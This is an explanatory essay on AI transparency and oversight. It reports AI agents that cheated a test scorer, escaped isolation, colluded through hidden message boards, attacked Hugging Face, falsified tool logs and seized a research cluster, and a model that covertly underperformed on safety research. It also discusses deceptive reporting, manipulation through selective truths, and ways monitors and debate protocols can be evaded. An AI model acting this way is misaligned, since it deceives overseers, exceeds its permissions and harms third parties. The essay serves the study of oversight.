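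The reviewer sees perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly lose evidence about what the model wants, which could have warned them before they trained its successors partly on its outputs.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it candid. The same review considers two other influences that may matter more than the small accident. Rewarding good-looking outputs can affect the reasoning indirectly, and training new models on text from older ones can pass on their habits of concealment. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, so a developer that hides the reasoning from graders still has to keep measuring monitorability.

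### Alarms and incentives

OpenAI also reads the internal activity of its models during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the activations at every token a model writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The system adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors.

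An alarm puts much less pressure on a model than a reward does, because reinforcement learning can adjust the weights after every batch of attempts, while a team may change its training plan a few dozen times. But an alarm still puts some pressure on the model. If the team responds to each alarm by going back to a saved copy and trying again until the alarms stop, it may keep a model that the classifiers happen to miss, much as Ofria's filter kept organisms that replicated slowly only in the test.

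How the team deals with the cause of an alarm is therefore important. If the billing agent lied because its grader gave full marks for a rewritten test, the engineer can correct the grader so that it no longer rewards that lie. OpenAI's guidelines recommend this kind of repair, including cleaning up training tasks and tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. The lie-detector experiments, by design, left the reward for lying in place. If developers remove that reward, training is less likely to teach the model to evade the detector, though they can only correct the graders whose mistakes they know about.

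## The limits of the overseer who reads the evidence

An alarm helps only if somebody reads it in time, understands it and judges it well. Even if the engineer has a tool whose output about the billing agent is always accurate, she could still approve a dangerous release because she can't make sense of the output, because the agent has influenced how she interprets it, or because it sits in a log that nobody opens until after the release.

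### Eliciting latent knowledge

The engineer already has the concepts she needs to understand "the fortieth test still fails", so she could easily read an accurate account of the agent's computation. A more capable model may rely on concepts that no person has. She would then need a translation, and the obvious way to get one is to train a second network to answer her questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why that network might mislead her.

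"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Planning software then picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the cameras. For example, a thief might take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the photograph, so its activations probably contain the fact that the diamond is gone. Information that a model uses but doesn't put in its output is called latent knowledge.

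To get at that knowledge, the developers add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They might train it like this:

1. People watch the footage from many cases and answer the question.
2. The reporter answers the same question from the activations.
3. Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs.

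Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates what the predictor knows. The other, which they call the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would say and gives that answer. The two agree whenever the person is right, so correct labels can't distinguish between them. They disagree when a thief has fooled the camera, which is when the developers need the reporter most.

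Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions and get 100 wrong because thieves have fooled them. The human simulator matches all 10,000 answers and the direct translator only 9,900, so training favours the simulator. If the developers keep only the answers they are sure about, both reporters match them all, and the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Imitating a person may well be easier than translating unfamiliar concepts.

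The engineer could run into the same problem. If she trained a reporter on her own past judgments and asked it whether a repair had worked, it might answer yes whenever the test log would convince her, even if the repair had failed. She would then learn only what she would have concluded from the log herself.

This argument shows only that human labels don't rule out the human simulator; training might still not produce one. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, which is a demanding standard. Probes trained on simple true and false statements sometimes generalise well, which suggests that training can find something closer to translation. Natural language autoencoders also avoid part of the problem, because their reward doesn't depend on whether a person would agree with their descriptions. However, their descriptions of a model's reasoning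 are still hard to confirm.

One natural remedy is to give the labellers AI assistants that inspect the vault, compare camera angles and explain the machinery. Thieves would then fool the labellers less often, and a reporter that imitated them would be wrong less often too. Christiano and colleagues objected that training might give a model an understanding of the world that people and their assistants couldn't reach by investigation. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on how much assistants can improve human judgment.

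### Debate

The most fully worked-out form of assistance is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards whichever wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a program:

1. The coding debater submits the change.
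2. The reviewing debater claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The coder traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right.
4. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a library (a package of existing code), and says the library doesn't behave as the coder claims.
5. The coder cites the library's documentation.
6. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
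7. The judge looks up which version is installed.

The judge settles one narrow fact, and whoever was wrong about it loses, so she never has to understand the whole change. If each exchange narrows the dispute to a tenth of what was left, six exchanges can narrow it from a million lines of code to one. In the billing case, a reviewing debater could point out that the agent had rewritten the fortieth test, and the engineer would have to open only one file.

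Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could use such debates to rule correctly on problems far too complex for her to solve, assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in experiments with language models as debaters and judges, but those experiments used standard datasets, where researchers already know the answers.

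### Arguments too hard to check

Debaters with limited computing power face the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into a hundred difficult subclaims, one of which is false. The honest opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it, so it has to pick a subclaim to challenge at random, with a 1% chance of being right. The judge sees a long argument that nobody has refuted. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after such arguments had emerged in experiments without anyone designing them.

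In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had solved the problem by giving up the narrowing process. They required a debater to write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, the debater would have to document every piece of code and answer every plausible objection in advance, which loses much of the saving that made debate attractive.

Their newer method keeps the narrowing but gives the two debaters different jobs:

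1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each subclaim is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until the question is small enough for a person to judge.

In the older form of debate, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Now Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither of them can find one. Bob can give each of the hundred subclaims a 99% chance of being true, which allows for about one false subclaim, and one is enough to undermine Alice's conclusion. Alice could object that some subclaim deserves more than 99%, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so on average objecting gains her nothing.

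Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with this method, an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computing effort comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can beat any dishonest Bob if she can break her claim into solvable subclaims in a stable way.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on its conclusion. Suppose that Alice's program is correct, but her argument needs all hundred subclaims to be true. Bob can again assign each a probability of 99%. Alice can show that he is too low on any one of them, but only by one percentage point, and his doubts about the other ninety-nine remain, so she loses even though she is right. She would do better with many overlapping tests, so that her conclusion holds even if several turn out to be weak evidence.

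The method therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable when people make the final judgments, because a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many rough judgments deserves suspicion anyway. But a developer might lose useful work this way. Nobody knows how much of the work people want from advanced AI has a stable argument in its favour, or how often a model could find one.

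The proofs also cover only yes-or-no questions where a proof of either answer can be checked efficiently with access to human judgment. They assume that both debaters play nearly as well as they can, which real training may not achieve. An earlier version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. The result is still important because it shows that a dishonest debater doesn't automatically win by being confusing. That possibility had looked like a serious obstacle to the whole approach.

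### Steering with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still have a distorted view of everything else. In the opening example of manipulation, the billing agent truthfully mentioned a deadline and five clean reviews. A tool that confirmed each statement might even make the engineer more confident, because it would indicate that the agent was being honest. To expose the manipulation, a tool would have to show why the agent chose those facts and left out the fortieth test.

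*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom of choice mathematically. It uses the form of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024. One debater works through a long computation and states a probability for the result of each step. The other can object to any step, and the judge then estimates that step's probability herself. The first debater loses only if its figure differs from hers by more than a set margin.

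Within that margin, the debater can shade its figures with little risk. Holland and colleagues suppose that it does so to convey something about a hidden question that the judge wasn't asked to decide. Each round conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, if a coin lands on its favoured side 51% of the time, you learn almost nothing about which side that is from one toss, but after 10,000 tosses you could name the side correctly about 98% of the time.

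They also propose a partial defence, in which the judge checks whether the debater's figures lean the same way over many rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits only the strategy they studied.

Their result establishes that a guarantee of correct verdicts leaves room for a debater to pursue another aim at the same time. It doesn't establish that a debater could manipulate a trained overseer, because it concerns the information in a transcript rather than what anyone comes to believe. No people took part, and the extra information need not be misleading. As evidence that models can exploit the room this guarantee leaves, Holland and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims.

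*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, provides more direct evidence of persuasive skill. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experts in this study were the rival persuaders, so it doesn't measure how well an expert in spotting manipulation would resist persuasion.

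An overseer has some protection that a potential donor lacks. She can open the test file, take a day to think, or ask a colleague who hasn't spoken to the agent. She can also require the agent to answer a fixed list of questions, which gives it less choice about what to mention. But a donor hears one appeal, while an overseer may read the same model's reports every day for months. If training rewards the model for reports that people approve, the model may learn what persuades people like her without planning to manipulate anyone. The persuasion study gives good reason to distrust an overseer's impression that a model is trustworthy, but it is much weaker evidence against an overseer who decides by checking specific facts.

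### The cost of reading everything

Checking facts takes time, as an inquiry in the summer of 2026 illustrates. On 11–13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

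A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through roughly 20,000 tokens an hour. If every transcript were only a million tokens long, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, more than thirty years of full-time work. The investigators had six days on site. They handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for three people to check.

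METR describes the AI readers as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader was asked to review the first one's account and said it might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

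The investigators saw no sign that the readers were lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and made up about 5% of the agents involved. An overseer that relies on AI assistants therefore inherits their blind spots and has to trust them to some extent. The investigators still thought the assistance was worthwhile, because they couldn't have done the work in that time without it.

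Live monitoring is easier than this kind of inquiry because a monitor can look for known warning signs and doesn't have to reconstruct the whole sequence of events. But a monitor that looks only for known signs may miss a new kind of misconduct.

### What the agents' records showed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve data as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

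Many of the agents wrote down their doubts as they worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that described its attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another saw what the rest were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Anyone who had read either passage at the time would have known something was badly wrong.

The agents put a lot of effort into concealment, but Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, says in his summary of the findings that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They wanted to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents falsified tool records to show a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule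 out subtler ones.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found the falsified output in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from those transcripts. If they don't, a monitor that compares a model's reasoning with its actions may sometimes be using a falsified record of those actions.

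The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought, although a scorer with access to their full transcripts could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the agents had never learned to account for a grader reading it. If that guess is right, the rule against showing graders the reasoning kept the agents from falsifying the most informative part of the record.

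The records are also relevant to debate, which depends on each debater exploiting the other's mistakes. Some of the July agents accepted almost certain failure on their own tasks so that others could learn more about the scorer. Unlike debaters, they were not rewarded for beating one another, so the comparison is imperfect. But a developer who sets two copies of such a model against each other should check that they actually compete.

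### Who was reading

Before July, OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but it acknowledges that the monitors weren't running on these evaluations. The company had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers because they block dangerous work and would have hidden what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and reports.

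People did notice parts of what was happening, as OpenAI's two accounts show.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on a shared internal service | No response reported |
| Late May | Used the service to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Used the service as a message board during an ExploitGym run | An alert led responders to the run, and on-call staff advised that it didn't have to stop |
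| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | Staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | No response from OpenAI reported |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
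| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents with the attack |

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not from their attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer.

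On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert fired, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the improvised message board. They had an accurate report and enough time to act on it. According to OpenAI, the existence of the board and the significance of the messages were still "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the outage in early July. The company's staff collectively knew enough to justify stopping the tests, but nobody with the authority to stop them had put the information together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI says some of them should have led to an earlier response.

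OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made the estimate after using what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and no outsider has checked it. The agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the events of May from their review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts it saw were from 7 July or later.

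### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring for all other tool use too. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about which concerns staff must pass on, who must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Those rules address what went wrong on 27 June more directly than the extra monitoring does.

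The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly described what they were doing. With Astra, OpenAI has extended its monitoring just as the text it monitors is becoming less informative.

More monitoring also means more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 agent runs, roughly the scale of the July tests. If staff spend the full half-hour that OpenAI allows for ruling out each alarm, the 200 false alarms would take 100 hours. After dismissing so many, staff may also dismiss a real one. OpenAI is working on systems that would shut down an evaluation if staff don't respond, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay of waiting for staff, but each false alarm would then stop legitimate work, and the company would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive.

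## Which safety plans each view makes acceptable

An alarm can stop a model, but it doesn't show how to build a better one. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah argued about this difference in 2019. Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, was the sceptic Barnett answered with his comparison to bridges. Shah is an AI safety researcher who later joined Google DeepMind.

### Noticing a problem or solving it

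Shah conceded at the start that people shouldn't count on transparency if they expect AI to become powerful very suddenly or if they want proof that a system is safe. He argued for relying on ordinary engineering practice, assuming that AI improves gradually and that the first failure isn't fatal. Looking inside the system is an obvious part of that practice. He also suspected that Olah, Hubinger and Barnett would not defend transparency on these grounds.

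Dai replied with the example of social media. Many people think that recommendation algorithms harm public debate, but companies keep using them because nobody has a technical fix and competition discourages them from stopping. Shah answered that engineering lets people notice trouble before it becomes a catastrophe. Withdrawing the product then depends on social coordination, which includes agreeing that something is wrong. He doubted that most people outside their community believed something was wrong with recommendation algorithms.

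Dai accepted that transparency could help people notice a misaligned AI. But he thought it would be impractically expensive to use transparency to solve alignment, for example by translating a network into readable code and having people give feedback on its reasoning. He still supported the research because he thought every approach had a low chance of success and the field should try many.

They got this far without disagreeing about how accurate any tool was. Suppose a tool catches 90% of deceptive models, and developers use it on ten successive generations of AI, each with a 10% chance of being deceptive. The chance that at least one deceptive model gets through is just under 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If people can recover from such a failure, many would accept that risk. If the first deceptive model to get through takes control for good, it is nearly a one-in-ten chance of permanent disaster.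 A tool that missed only 1% would lower the figure to about 1%, which someone who expects a fatal failure might still refuse. (All these figures are invented.)

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of the alignment problem supposes that an AI will at some point have a real opportunity to disempower humanity. Developers can test the AI only where it has no such opportunity, and they can't go back and retrain it after it takes one. He doesn't consider this hopeless, since the first human Moon landing succeeded after many tests of other kinds, and he is confident that a friend wouldn't shoot him even though the friend has never had a gun. He wants developers to increase an AI's abilities while it is still contained and get to know the finished system before giving it dangerous opportunities. Developers therefore have some control over whether progress is gradual in the sense that matters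 for safety.

The distinction between noticing and solving came up again in 2026, when OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline to build new safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* welcomed the decision but argued that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest symptom, and can succeed if it uses each incident to find the underlying problem.

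### Where transparency could come from

In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith sorted the possible sources of transparency into three groups. One of them, open agency, means building an understandable agent from opaque parts. For example, a billing agent might consist of several opaque models that pass plans and results to one another in plain English. A faithful chain of thought is another example. Carlsmith considers open agency the approach closest to what developers already do. Each part should also be easier to keep safe, because it can be less capable than the whole agent and have fewer opportunities to do harm. But an agent built this way may cost more or perform worse than a single opaque model, and bad reasoning could still happen inside the parts.

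Another option is interpretability, from detailed work on circuits to simple probes. The last is a new kind of AI that doesn't depend on opaque networks, perhaps one that people program like traditional software. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety put too much weight on this last option, particularly if powerful AI is close. He finds it more promising as a task for early AI systems.

He also thinks developers could make a lot of progress without transparency, through what he calls behavioural science. People learn to trust their friends without scanning their brains, and developers can test an AI in far more situations than any psychologist could test a person. He hopes this might justify about as much trust as people place in other people. However, he still wouldn't be comfortable giving an AI the option of taking over the world, because he wouldn't be comfortable giving a person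 that option either.

Someone can therefore be pessimistic about transparency and still fairly optimistic about AI. The plans below start with those that rely most on transparency.

### A scan that decides the release

Amodei expects examinations like his "brain scan" to be a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models. He opposes legally requiring them for now, because it isn't clear what a law should specify. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

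A clean scan is enough to approve a model only if the tool can support a claim about the whole model that holds even if the model is deceptive. In Hubinger's tree this is level 7, which nobody has reached. Someone who thinks deception is very unlikely can accept a weaker claim.

A plan that relies on scanning a model for dangerous intentions would fail if the model evaded the scan, and it might fail even if the scan worked perfectly. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people could know a moderately capable system is planning to kill them and still not know how to build a more capable one that isn't. If one company refuses to run the dangerous system, another may build it a couple of years later.

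How much this objection matters depends on why the model failed the scan. If a training method produces a deceptive model one time in ten, a developer who discards models that fail and retrains will soon have one that isn't deceptive. If the method produces a deceptive model every time, the scan will reject every model until it passes one by mistake. The repeated rejections give the developer good evidence that the method is dangerous, but no replacement for it. Carlsmith describes the same gap as the difference between reading an AI's motives and being able to rewrite them, since developers could learn that a model is scheming without being able to make it stop.

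### Training steered by transparency

Hubinger and Olah hoped to close this gap by using transparency during training. Their plan needs tools that stay accurate when training rewards the model for passing their checks, or tools that prevent deception from developing. The plan would fail if the model learned to evade them, as models did in some of the experiments with lie detectors.

Testing a model with fake opportunities to seize power has a related problem. If the model tries to seize power and developers train it not to, it may lose the desire for power, or it may just get better at recognising fakes. To tell which had happened, developers would need the transparency they were trying to do without.

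*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also describes a less direct method, deliberate design. Researchers would learn why their models work and use that knowledge to design the next ones, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores best. Olah compares today's practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen bridges built that way wouldn't know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once engineers analyse structures, people notice when an analysis is missing.

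Deliberate design is the best available answer to Yudkowsky, since a designer who understood why a model became deceptive would know what to change. It could also speed up AI progress. Olah accepts this downside because he expects the benefits to be larger. If understanding is no better than automated trial and error at producing good models, his method won't speed up progress, but it won't change how developers design models either.

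OpenAI does not let graders see a model's chain of thought. The company gives up the chance to correct this reasoning directly because doing so could make it less informative.

### Microscope AI

Olah has also proposed an alternative to building agents, which he calls microscope AI. People could train a model to predict a large body of data, study it with interpretability tools, and act on what they learn. The model itself would never take an action. Olah compares this with Google Translate. The existing service gives people translations, whereas microscope AI would give them the knowledge of languages contained in the network.

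An overseer of a microscope AI wouldn't have to catch it lying in a report or rewriting a test, because it does neither. Hubinger adds that systems built to act seem much more likely to develop goals of their own. But interpretability tools would have to extract knowledge that people don't have and present it in a form people can use, which is harder than detecting a fault. If Olah's curve is right and models beyond human level use concepts alien to people, the most valuable knowledge would be the hardest to interpret.

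This already exists on a small scale. Amodei mentions research in which interpretability helped scientists understand patterns that models had found in DNA and protein data.

Competition is the main threat to the plan. Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to keep up with agents, so he mostly bets on other uses of interpretability. He thought the plan might still work if AI researchers changed what they value, or if the leading coalition were so far ahead that it could use only microscopes for a while, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents. The companies that lead the field in 2026 sell agents, and OpenAI's recent models run programs, browse the web and do office work.

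### Several imperfect checks

Nanda doesn't expect any tool to be highly reliable against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. He therefore wants several layers of defence. A tool that is no more accurate than the others still helps if it catches problems they miss. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach, with Shah as its first author, is similar. Developers try to train an aligned model, and also use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the model turns out to be misaligned. Interpretability is one of several techniques that support both efforts.

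In November 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards as "defense in depth". OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure that a model is aligned. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as the model gains more access.

A second check helps less the more its misses overlap with those of the first. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at sabotage and two checks each miss 10% of them. The first check misses 100 attempts. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all attempts get past both. If the second check instead misses 50 of those 100, 5% get past both. Each check still catches 90% on its own, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

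| Number of checks | Attempts that get past all of them, if independent | The same, if each extra check misses half of what is left | Honest work flagged, if each check independently flags 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.08% | 33.7% |

Three independent checks let through one attempt in a thousand. If checks overlap as much as in the third column, a developer would need eight to match that rate, and those eight might wrongly flag a third of all honest work.

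The tests of GPT-6 Astra include examples of both patterns. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage, its actions usually revealed sabotage that its reasoning did not, so monitoring both worked better than monitoring its reasoning alone. A model that deliberately underperforms may take no suspicious action, and in that case monitoring its actions and monitoring its reasoning are likely to fail together.

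Checks can also share a hidden weakness. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings included an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Adding monitors doesn't help if an agent can hide its actions from all of them. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

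Layers also work much better if staff act on the first alarm. If the layers together miss 1% of attempts, a model that is shut down after its first failed attempt has a 1% chance of success. If staff let it keep trying, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

Someone who expects a single failure to be fatal is unlikely to accept this plan for a superintelligence. Nanda doesn't claim the plan would be safe for one. He sees three options for such systems: don't build them, use less capable AIs to research better methods, or deploy them with imperfect safeguards and "roll the dice".

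### AI researchers trusted only so far

Carlsmith's best guess is that people will learn to align superintelligence, with a lot of help from earlier AI systems. Nanda is also open to this. OpenAI is moving in this direction in security. Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

The tools then only have to work on AI systems much less capable than a superintelligence. These systems will probably still have to write out long pieces of reasoning, and people or other models can check some of their results. The plan fails if the AI systems doing safety research do it badly on purpose and nobody can tell, or if the systems that examine other models start to cooperate with those models.

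thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* covers the most relevant evidence so far. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then built a coding test with matched tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the hidden criteria when the researchers presented the work as research on capabilities, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. In most of the sessions where the researchers had first noticed the problem, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

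Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that Astra might find the tasks suspicious but avoid refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits his explanation. Safety research often involves asking a model to write deceptive prompts or get around safeguards, so a model trained to avoid such things could easily become reluctant to help.

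If Williams is right, developers may be able to fix this by changing how they describe the work or train the model. But even if the cause was harmless, the monitors still missed the problem. Astra did worse work without disclosing it, and people found out by noticing the poor results and then running a controlled comparison. Poor results would be harder to notice where nobody knows what a good result looks like, as is common in research.

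Soares drew the much stronger conclusion that it was time to back off before starting a loop in which AI improves AI. He took the surprise as a sign that "you have no idea what's going on in there".

### Holding back until the systems can be understood

Soares and Yudkowsky expect a failure to be fatal and don't trust the available tools, so they would rather nobody built powerful AI for now. This plan depends the least on today's tools, but people would eventually have to rely heavily on some future tool to determine when it was safe to continue.

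By November 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were debating options that included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report on these discussions, based on more than two dozen people familiar with them. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable than earlier ones and harder to control. On 22 November, Pachocki argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had committed to a general halt.

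Keeping a model inside the company is a weaker safety measure than it sounds. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't eliminate the risk, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

A pause also needs other developers to join it or to be far behind, and suspicion about the companies' motives makes agreement harder. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many of the companies' safety concerns are, he thinks, sincere, but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals and could gain from rules that restrict them. This incentive doesn't affect whether the concerns are correct, and OpenAI's findings about Astra, for instance, are not good advertising. But Shah's kind of coordination requires people to agree that there is a problem, and they are less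 likely to agree if they suspect that the warning is a sales tactic.

### Spending a lead

In 2025, Amodei proposed that the United States enforce export controls on advanced chips, which he believed could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful AI, without everyone having to stop. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach that level of AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

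His plan suits someone who expects interpretability to succeed, but slightly late. If the tools need twenty years, or can never work on a deceptive superintelligence, two years won't help much.

It isn't clear that American companies have the lead over China that Amodei had in mind. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of competing models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. That is well short of a year, though it isn't an exact measure of the lead over China, because it includes open models from other countries and leaves out models Chinese companies keep private.

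Companies did slow down in 2026, but for weeks at a time and mostly to improve security. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to look for more evidence of alignment. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, the company paused training of its most capable models again until 1 October while it strengthened its defences and had teams of agents try to break out of them. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of training to improve safety. These decisions show that the companies will accept some delay, but none of the delays was long enough for interpretability to catch up as Amodei imagined.

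### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 knowing that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model with High capabilities. For a model at the Critical level, which Astra had reached in cybersecurity, the company must also do so during development. This requirement concerns total risk, so weaker monitoring needn't block a release if other safeguards make up for it. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

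OpenAI argued that they did. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one, and Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests. The worst monitoring results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to hide, and OpenAI found no coded reasoning. It also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools.

This is a reasonable argument for someone who believes in layers, because one layer got stronger as another got weaker. Someone who wants a certified scan would reject it, because the evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from tests that Astra often recognised as tests, and its reasoning has become a less reliable way to check them. The later discovery about safety research also weakens the argument, because the monitors missed Astra's poor work even though nobody had told Astra to hide it.

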